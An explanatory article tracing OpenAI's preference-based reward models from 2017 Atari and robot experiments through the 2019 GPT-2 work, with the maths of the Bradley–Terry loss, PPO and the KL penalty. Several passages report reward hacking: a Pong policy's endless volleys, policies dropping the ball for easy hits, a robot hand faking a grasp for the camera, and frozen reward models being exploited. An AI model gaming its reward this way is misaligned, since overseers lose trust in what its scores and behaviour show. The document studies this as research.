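# OpenAI's scalar reward models from Atari preferences (2017) to InstructGPT (2022)

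## What is a scalar reward model, and how does it learn from comparisons?

A scalar reward model is a neural network that takes in a behaviour or a piece of text and returns a single number (a scalar), which should be higher the more people tend to prefer that behaviour or text. Researchers train it on human comparisons, in which a person looks at two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. They then train another network to produce attempts that score well. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, at first together with DeepMind, built a series of these reward models, from networks that judged short clips of Atari games and simulated robots to the one behind InstructGPT, the version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

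In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. This works well when the reward is easy to compute, as with the points in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered tasks where it is not. To train a robot to scramble an egg, someone would have to write "well scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the intention will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what was wanted. One of their test cases was a backflip by a simulated robot, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Summaries of text are also hard to score by formula. A standard automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares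 with a human-written one, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, note that critics have found it a poor match for human judgments.

Most people can tell which of two backflips, or which of two summaries, is better. Demonstrations also use human knowledge, but they require a person who can perform the task, and it is hard to show a machine with many joints and a non-human body how to move. A person could also score every attempt directly, but Christiano and colleagues ruled that out because deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would require too much human time. Instead, the reward model learns from a limited number of human judgments and then scores as many attempts as the training needs.

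Christiano and colleagues used comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran into the same problem with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and their experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers. However, a comparison records which attempt was better but not by how much, so the size of the difference has to be inferred using a statistical assumption.

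### The parts and the loop

The policy is the network being trained. Given a situation, it assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, which are joystick moves in a game or tokens (words and fragments of words) in a text. Labelers, usually paid contractors, compare its outputs.

In the language work, both the policy and the reward model start as a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. "Pretrained" means that it has already learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and a final layer uses that list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the list has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. To make a reward model, researchers replace the final layer with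 a scalar head, a linear layer whose single output is, in this case, a weighted sum of the 1,280 entries. The head's weights start out random, so its first scores are meaningless. The 2017 networks took game frames and robot states as input and had no pretrained language model underneath, but they also output a single number.

Stiennon and colleagues lay out the procedure as a loop:

1. Sample several outputs for the same prompt, from the current policy among other sources, and ask labelers which of two is better.
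2. Train the reward model to predict those choices.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's number as the reward.

The loop can then start again with new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. Repeating it matters because a policy that has changed a lot produces outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on.

For language models, researchers first train a pretrained model further to imitate human-written examples of the task. Theresulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model gives the policy a sensible starting point. In 2020 the examples were short summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and in 2022 they were answers that labelers wrote for this purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) counts this stage as step 1, so its numbering differs from the list above.

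The algorithm that trains the language policies is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO samples outputs from the policy, makes the actions that turned out better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and removes the incentive to move any action's probability by more than a set proportion, 20% for example, before it samples again. The limit does real work. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit at all. (The 2017 reward-learning experiments relied on two older algorithms, A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robots.)

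PPO compares the reward with a prediction from the value function, a network that estimates the reward still to come. If a summary scores 1.5, PPO makes it more likely when the value function had predicted 0.5 and less likely when it had predicted 2.5. Without this baseline, updates would be noisier because some posts are easier to summarize than others. The baseline is especially useful for text because the reward model scores only the finished summary, so the policy gets no score from it for the tokens along the way.

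### From a choice to a loss

What remains is the training of the reward model itself. The labelers supply choices, the network has to supply numbers, and the bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of taste tests and tournaments. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) set it out in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, every item has a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths together. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

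P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b)

An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so let the score r be the logarithm of the strength: r(A) = log a and r(B) = log b. Substituting, and then dividing the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)), gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

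where σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a labeler prefers A.

Good scores are those that make the labelers' actual choices probable. Multiplying the probabilities of thousands of choices is clumsy, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that smaller is better. Each comparison then contributes the pairwise loss:

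loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. Had the labeler picked the other summary, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Each training step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with equal force. That force is the slope of the loss, and it equals the probability the model gave to the summary the labeler rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Confident mistakes therefore produce large corrections, while pairs the model already predicts well hardly change it.

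In its classic use, the formula fits a separate strength for each item, and judges compare each item many times. A reward model can't fit a separate strength for each text, because almost every text it scores is new. Instead, a network computes the scores, and all the comparisons train the same weights. What the network learns from one pair of summaries therefore also affects its scores for summaries that nobody has compared, and can make those scores better or worse.

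The assumption behind the formula is fairly strong. If labelers prefer A to B by odds of 2 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. It cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also puts every judge on one scale. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, repeats an example from his paper with Milton Terry thirty years earlier, in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three different diets. One taster preferred the first diet's roast in 1 of its 10 comparisons, the other in 7 of 10. When the model is fitted to each taster separately, with the strengths of the three roasts adding up to 1, that roast's strength is 0.05 for the first taster and 0.53 for the second. Fitting the pooled data gives 0.25, which describes neither taster. A reward model trained on the choices of many labelers does the same kind of averaging.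 Still, Bradley reports that the model usually fitted well in his long experience with food and consumer tests, so these limitations justify checking the fit but not expecting it to be poor.

### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.5 and 10.5. The difference is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. In Bradley and Terry's model, multiplying all the strengths by a constant likewise changes no probability, so they required the strengths to sum to 1.

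For language models, labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the loss. Strictly, then, we can't infer that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another. If scores are comparable across prompts, it has to be because of how the network generalizes.

Whether the reward's zero point matters to the policy depends on the task. For a single finished text, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answer is best, though the value function has to learn the constant. In a game that can end early, the zero point matters a lot, because a constant bonus at every step favours staying alive and a constant deduction favours dying quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks, for the separate reason that an ending gives away information about the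 goal.

The loss does depend on the spread of the scores. Multiplying scores of 1.5 and 0.5 by ten raises the predicted probability that the first item wins from 0.73 to 0.99995. In principle, the labelers' choices therefore determine the spread, with a gap of 1 meaning odds of about 2.7 to 1. But if one item wins every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and something other than the data has to keep it finite. Bradley describes this case for products that always lose, whose estimated strength drops to zero. There is also no reason to expect log-odds to be convenient units for reinforcement learning. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the order of policies, but it can change the size of the training updates, and it makes a fixed KL penalty, the deduction for drifting away from the starting model, ten times weaker relative to the reward.

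So every system in the series needed a convention for setting the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to a mean of zero and also fixed the standard deviation, at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The small Atari value let them keep training settings that suited the real game score. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 over texts from the starting language model. Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written reference summaries to 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. Under these last two conventions, a positive score roughly means that the text scores above the average human-written example.

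### Where the ideas came from

This mathematics was decades old by 2017. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, though Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing it first, in the late 1920s, for chess tournaments. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what other options are available. His version also covers choices among more than two options, which is useful when labelers see several outputs at once. Christiano and colleagues cite Luce as well as Bradley and Terry, and compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points also predicts who wins. A score gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. The exact shape of the curve seems to matter little. An older model by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone uses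 a curve based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually give very similar fits.

The idea of learning a reward from preferences also already existed. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do. The robot shows a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and picks the next behaviour to show. On two small test problems, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, instead had the expert compare two short runs that began in the same state.

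Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their basic approach follows Akrour's group and that their way of asking for feedback follows Wilson's. Those earlier systems relied on hand-coded features and linear functions of them. Christiano and colleagues claim scale as their own contribution. They used deep networks instead of hand-coded features and trained much more complex behaviours. The later papers kept the loop and the comparisons but changed most of the rest.

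The papers in order:

- 2017: Christiano and colleagues learn rewards for Atari games and simulated robots from pairs of short clips.
- 2018: Ibarz and colleagues publish further work on learning Atari games from human feedback.
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues build the reward model on GPT-2, for continuing and summarizing text.
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues concentrate on summaries of Reddit posts, with larger models in the style of GPT-3.
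- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues apply the method to the wide mix of requests that OpenAI's customers send, and call the result InstructGPT.

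## How did the 2017 reward predictor learn Atari games and robot movements from pairs of clips?

Christiano and colleagues called their reward model a reward predictor. It gave a reward to every time step, which in an Atari game lasts about a fifteenth of a second, whereas the later reward models for text give one score to a finished answer. People compared clips lasting one to two seconds, so training had to derive rewards for single time steps from judgments of whole clips. Meanwhile, the policy kept changing, and so did the clips it produced.

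### Collecting the comparisons

The three steps of the training loop ran in parallel as separate processes, without waiting for one another. The policy kept acting and learning while labelers compared its clips, and the reward model kept training on their choices and passing on its updated weights.

The labeler saw two clips side by side and could answer left, right, tie or can't tell. Most labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a short guide to each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. The instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. In BeamRider, for example, shooting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

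When a person judged two clips to be tied, each clip got a label of one half. The loss for a tied pair is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. It is lowest when both clips have the same score, so training on ties moves their scores closer together. "Can't tell" answers were left out of the data.

The system collected labels at a high rate early in training and a lower rate later. On Atari, it began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy. The reward model trained on these before the policy started learning, because a policy trained on a random reward can learn bad behavior that later training never corrects. The labeling rate had fallen to half its initial level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which gave more weight to the situations that the current policy encountered. In a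 run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 were no longer used by the end.

### From single frames to the score of a clip

The Atari network was tiny by later standards. It took the same input as the policy: the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. It had four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to pick out local patterns, with 16 filters each. These fed into a layer of 64 units and then a single output, the reward for that time step. The network had about 65,000 weights, assuming the convolutions didn't pad the edges of the image. For the robots, the network took in the simulator's readings and the robot's action, and had two layers of 64 units.

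Atari games show the score on the screen, so a network could have learned to read the reward from it. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black bar, and also covered Enduro's speedometer and BeamRider's count of enemy ships.

To compare two clips, the system added up the rewards of all the time steps in each, 25 of them for Atari, and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula:

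P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(Σr over clip 1 − Σr over clip 2)

If the first clip's rewards add up to 2.0 and the second's to 0.6, the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first is σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80. When the labeler prefers the first clip, the training step pushes up the rewards at all 25 of its time steps equally, because the label doesn't show which moment mattered. The network can learn which moments matter only because similar ones recur in many clips. Frames of an exploding enemy ship should appear mostly in preferred clips, and frames of empty flight in preferred and rejected clips alike, so over many comparisons the network learns to assign higher rewards to the explosions.

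Adding up rewards assumes that people judge a clip by how much good happens in it and don't care when it happens. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) challenged the first assumption and proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available from where it started. If a robot wastes a good starting position but still collects more reward than one that makes the best of a bad start, summed reward favours the first robot, while regret favours the second. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret fitted a set of human preferences better, but summed reward remains appealing because it makes learning a reward function simpler.

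The 2017 instructions probably narrowed the gap between the two. They told Atari labelers to ignore how the player had got into its situation and how many lives it had left. For Reacher, in which a robot arm has to touch a target, they also explained how to judge distance over a whole clip. An arm that was near the target for a while and then far away counted as worse than one that stayed at a medium distance throughout.

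### Coping with few labels and wrong ones

A few thousand labels is very little data for a neural network, so Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models instead of one. They trained each network on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, then normalized each network's outputs separately and averaged the results. For each network, they also held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, for validation. During training, they automatically adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio would mean that the network was memorizing its labels, and a lower one that the penalty was too strong.

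The system also used the ensemble to choose which pairs to label. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner of every pair, and sent the labeler the pairs on which the predictions differed most. The idea is that a label adds little information if all three networks already agree on the winner.

Human error needed a separate correction. Under the plain formula, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows, but a person can press the wrong key however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those random answers fall on each clip, so the predicted probability becomes

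P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

and never exceeds 0.95. Suppose the reward model puts one clip 5 points above the other and the labeler picks the lower one. With the plain formula the loss is 5.0, and the push to correct the scores is 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With the error term the loss is 2.9 and the push only 0.11, so training largely treats the answer as a slip. The push is strongest, at about 0.63, when the gap is around 1.5 points, where the labeler may well have a real reason to disagree.

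The last step rescaled the averaged reward to its fixed mean and spread. The system is sensitive to this step. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding the system and spending a couple of months on failed training runs. The fault was in the normalization of the rewards and the pixel data. The reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether a policy could learn from the model's scores.

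### How well it worked

Christiano and colleagues mostly used tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the system and used only to grade the result. They compared training from human labels, from a synthetic labeler that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, and from the true reward itself.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, although it was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also favoured behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they did clearly better. The instructions asked labelers to prefer an Ant that was standing upright, which helped the policy more than the upright bonus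 in the hand-written reward. These tasks were a fairly easy test of the reward model, because all the true rewards were simple polynomials of the robot's state that a much simpler model could have fitted.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games with 5,500 human labels. With synthetic labels, performance on BeamRider and Pong matched or came close to that of training on the real score after only 3,300 labels. Seaquest and Qbert approached that level more slowly, while Space Invaders and Breakout improved substantially but did not reach it. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The shortfall may be partly due to mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven working hours, which concentrate labels in narrow stretches of the game.

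On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, than in the joint paper that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout.

In Enduro, by contrast, a racing game in which the player scores by passing cars, the policy trained on human labels beat the one trained on the true score with the same family of algorithm. A policy that starts out steering at random hardly ever passes a car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from, and synthetic labels based on that score have the same weakness. People gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. But DQN, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, had already reached comparable results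 from the score alone, so the human labels made up for one algorithm's weak exploration.

All the curves for human labels come from single runs, while the synthetic ones average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Chance strongly affects such runs. When Rahtz reran a configuration that had worked on a very simple task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, it succeeded in only one run out of three. A single human-labeled run can show that learning is possible, but small differences in performance between human and synthetic labels mean little. One of the researchers provided the human labels for Reacher and the running robot Cheetah.

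The method clearly saved human time. In a 50-million-step Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 steps, about 0.6% of the policy's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already close, they expected little benefit from reducing the number of labels further.

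The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward, labeling the clips themselves. Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the policy to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background scenery disrupted this. The evidence for these behaviours is videos, because there was no true reward to score them against.

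OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. The robot trained on it did flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on comparisons. The announcement also describes a failure in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera because the labelers rewarded what looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. More labels from the same view would presumably have reinforced the same behavior.

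### What each part contributed

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic labels and several runs per variant.

Collecting all the labels at the start did the most conspicuous damage. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that had learned not to lose points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long volleys in which the same sequence repeated endlessly. The first clips had come from an untrained policy, so they showed the reward model only part of what the game is about. As Leike and colleagues explain it, the policy keeps exploring after the labels stop, and the reward model then has to guess the reward in situations on which it has no feedback. If it guesses too high, the policy learns to go there. With labels still coming in, a person who saw the volleys could mark them down. (OpenAI's later work on summaries nevertheless went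 back to collecting labels in large batches.)

On the robot tasks, training on comparisons of single frames worked much worse than training on comparisons of clips, and matching the clip results would have taken far more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Labelers needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length beyond which answering time grew in proportion to clip length.

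Another variant fitted the reward model to the true total reward of each clip, as if labelers could give perfect numerical scores. Comparisons worked much better than these scores on the robot tasks, where rewards vary so widely in size that they are difficult to predict. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the model had to predict little more than their sign. The main reason to use comparisons on Atari is therefore that people find them easier to give than scores.

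Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement was the least convincing part of the method. On some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random, and others had similar trouble with it. Rahtz reports in the code notes for the reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, that random pairs seemed more likely to succeed in early tests. That version learned Pong from synthetic labels, and learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. It did so without an ensemble, the adaptive penalty or the error term, so none of the three is essential on those tasks.

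Later results are mixed. The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) found that choosing pairs by disagreement or other measures of uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random, even though it led to more ties. In *LEMUR* (2026), Adikari, Peng and colleagues got only a modest gain from an uncertainty measure and kept to random pairs. Zhou and Biyik write in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) that disagreement is still the most common rule of this type. Its popularity seems to come as much from being easy to compute as from any reliable benefit. Rahtz asks whether the results are mixed because networks tend to disagree about strange pairs, which would leave the labeler too little time on ordinary play.

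### Adding demonstrations in 2018

A reward model trained on comparisons can only learn about behavior that appears in the clips. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must pass many obstacles before scoring, an untrained policy produces almost no clips worth preferring. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert, using three to nine episodes per game, and then improved it by reinforcement learning on a reward model. The reward network had the same layers as in 2017, but they used one network instead of an ensemble. They also chose clips at random, because choosing them by disagreement within an ensemble hadn't helped and had slowed training.

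The experiments covered nine games: six from the earlier study, plus Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which were added because they are especially hard to explore. Most runs used synthetic labels, up to 6,800 per run. Some runs also added automatic labels by pairing each early clip of the policy with a clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

Policies trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. The abstract gives the figure as seven games out of nine, which matches the results with only about 1,000 labels. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress, and in Qbert about 1,100 labels with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. But imitation can also limit a policy, as in Enduro, where the expert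 was fairly weak and demonstrations lowered the score.

The table gives average scores for the expert and for two policies that learned from the expert's demonstrations. One policy then trained on the true score, and the other on a reward model fitted to 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic ones.

| Game | Expert | True score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
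| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues call the results on Pong and Enduro superhuman. But in six of the nine games, the policy stayed well below the expert whose play it first learned from. A policy trained on the true score also fell well short in most of those six games, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

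Seaquest is the clearest case of comparisons losing information about reward. The player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The policy never learned to surface, because the reward from shooting enemies for longer outweighed the small penalty for the game ending. Bringing divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting, but the labels didn't record how much more. A synthetic labeler picks the higher-scoring clip whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often the labeler picks the lower-scoring clip, so a labeler that never errs provides only the order.

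The contractors' labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the labelers tried to help. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, so the policy could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which did not lower the real score, and the policy became passive. The same habit of crediting progress had helped in Enduro in 2017.

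To separate such differences of opinion from plain mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic labeler give wrong answers at various rates. Their human labelers had made mistakes in 5% to 10% of cases. Mistakes at that rate made little difference in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where few pairs of clips contain any reward. Mistakes can therefore explain part of the poor result in that game, but probably not the poor results in Pong and Breakout.

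### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy had a fully trained reward model from the first step, but it did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept climbing while the actual score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly. This is reward hacking, which also caused the Pong volleys, but here it happened with reward models that had already trained a successful policy.

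One weakness the policies exploited was the reward predictor's imprecise timing. The learned rewards matched the true ones closely over spans of 1,000 steps but only roughly over 25, so a policy could repeatedly collect reward at slightly the wrong moment. Continued labeling tends to close such a loophole, because the exploit soon shows up in the clips and the labeler marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, although with continued labeling the score sometimes dipped temporarily while the predicted reward rose.

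*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) systematically repeated this test of training new policies from scratch on a frozen reward model, using the simulated robot HalfCheetah and again synthetic labels. Training the first policy for longer between rounds of comparisons made it better but made the new policies worse. The researchers' explanation is that a skilled policy produces almost nothing but good clips, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour with which every new policy begins. In a small two-room grid world, averaging an ensemble of five reward models removed the failures, because the networks' spuriously high scores for unfamiliar places partly cancelled out. The ensemble made almost no difference to the policy trained alongside the reward model, so testing only that policy would not have revealed this benefit.

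## What changed in 2019 when the reward model was built on a language model?

The Atari reward model had about 65,000 weights and had to learn from labels alone what players should do. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had pretrained on a large collection of web pages. The version they used had 774 million weights, about 12,000 times as many as the Atari model.

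The researchers tried four tasks. In two of them, the policy continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens. Labelers picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the remaining two tasks, the policy summarized Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in at most 75 tokens. Like the reward model, the policy began as a copy of GPT-2. For the style tasks, the researchers had trained that copy further on books. For the summarization tasks, the main runs started from the original GPT-2, without the initial training on human-written examples that later became standard.

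### One score for a whole response

The 2019 network gives one score to a finished response, whereas the 2017 network gave a reward to every time step. GPT-2 takes in the prompt and the response as a single sequence. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which examines the code OpenAI released, the network computes a number at every token, but the program keeps only the last one. GPT-2 works from left to right, so only the representation at the last token can draw on the complete text.

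Giving the whole text one score suits it better than adding up scores for separate tokens. A single false clause can ruin an otherwise good summary, and the omission of the main point can't be traced to any particular token. But the policy gets only one number for up to 75 choices of token, so it needs many attempts to learn which choices mattered.

Pretraining matters because the labels contain little information. A network that started with random weights would have to learn both English and what labelers mean by a happy continuation from a few thousand choices between continuations. GPT-2 has already learned a great deal about English, because keeping track of who is speaking and the mood of the scene helps it predict the next word of a story. The scalar head starts out random, but its input is a representation that already contains much of the relevant information. Training then adjusts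 the head and the rest of the network together. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that this is why the style tasks needed so few labels. They point to earlier work by Alec Radford and others at OpenAI, in which a model trained only to generate text could learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), working on the same problem at the same time in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University, made a more direct comparison in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. They put a small trainable network on top of different text encoders and measured how well its scores correlated with the ratings. The correlation was 0.51 with BERT, a pretrained language model, and 0.32 and 0.35 with two encoders whose only pretrained part was vectors for single words. ROUGE's correlation was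 only 0.26 to 0.29, even though it uses a human-written reference and the learned reward doesn't.

Pretraining didn't help in every design. When Böhm and colleagues used an architecture that only measures similarity between sentences, BERT did worse than the simpler encoders. They also froze BERT's weights, partly because they had little data, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's.

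### Choosing the best of four

For each prompt, a labeler saw four responses and picked the best. The reward model scores all four, and the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) ]

The fraction, known as a softmax, turns four scores into four probabilities that add up to 1. Ziegler and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which must be a mistake, because minimizing the printed expression would train the network to give the labeler's choice the lowest score.

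If the four responses score 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and the labeler picks the first, the softmax gives that response a probability of 0.58, so the loss is about 0.55. The training step raises its score with a gradient of size 0.42 and lowers the other three with gradients of size 0.21, 0.13 and 0.08, so the highest-scoring rejected response gets the largest downward correction.

With two responses, the fraction reduces to σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and the loss is the ordinary pairwise loss. The four-way version is Luce's choice model, which assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on the others. Near-duplicates are known to break this rule. If two of the four summaries are almost identical, people who like that kind of summary will split their choices between them, and each will look less popular than it is. All four training samples came from a single policy, so similar options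 must have been fairly common.

Labelers saw four responses at a time so that each comparison gave more information for the time spent reading. A Reddit post could run to 500 tokens and a summary to 75. At those lengths, choosing between two summaries means reading 650 tokens and shows that one beats the other. Choosing among four means reading 800 tokens and shows that one beats the other three, but not how those three rank.

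An earlier version of the system had asked labelers to rate responses from 1 to 10. At best, a rating contains more information than a choice, but Ziegler and colleagues ran into several practical problems. Good labelers often used the scale differently, so their ratings had to be normalized before being combined. If most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training, because labelers adjusted their standards as the policy's outputs changed. Choosing among four responses avoids this drift because labelers only compare texts shown together.

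Böhm and colleagues started from ratings, with five crowd workers scoring each summary on a three-point scale. They averaged the ratings and tried both predicting the average and training with the pairwise loss on pairs derived from the ratings. The pairwise method gave a slightly higher correlation (0.51 against 0.49). Ratings can evidently work when people give them once, on a fixed set of texts, and several people rate each text. Ziegler and colleagues needed labels for a policy that kept changing, and most of their texts got only one label.

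### The KL penalty

A policy that trains on nothing but the reward model's score will move towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the labelers have seen. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained it on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the response's probability under the policy, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3.0, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. If it is half as likely, it gains 0.07 points. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the deduction equals β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, given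 here in nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already used such a constraint to fine-tune models for music and dialogue.

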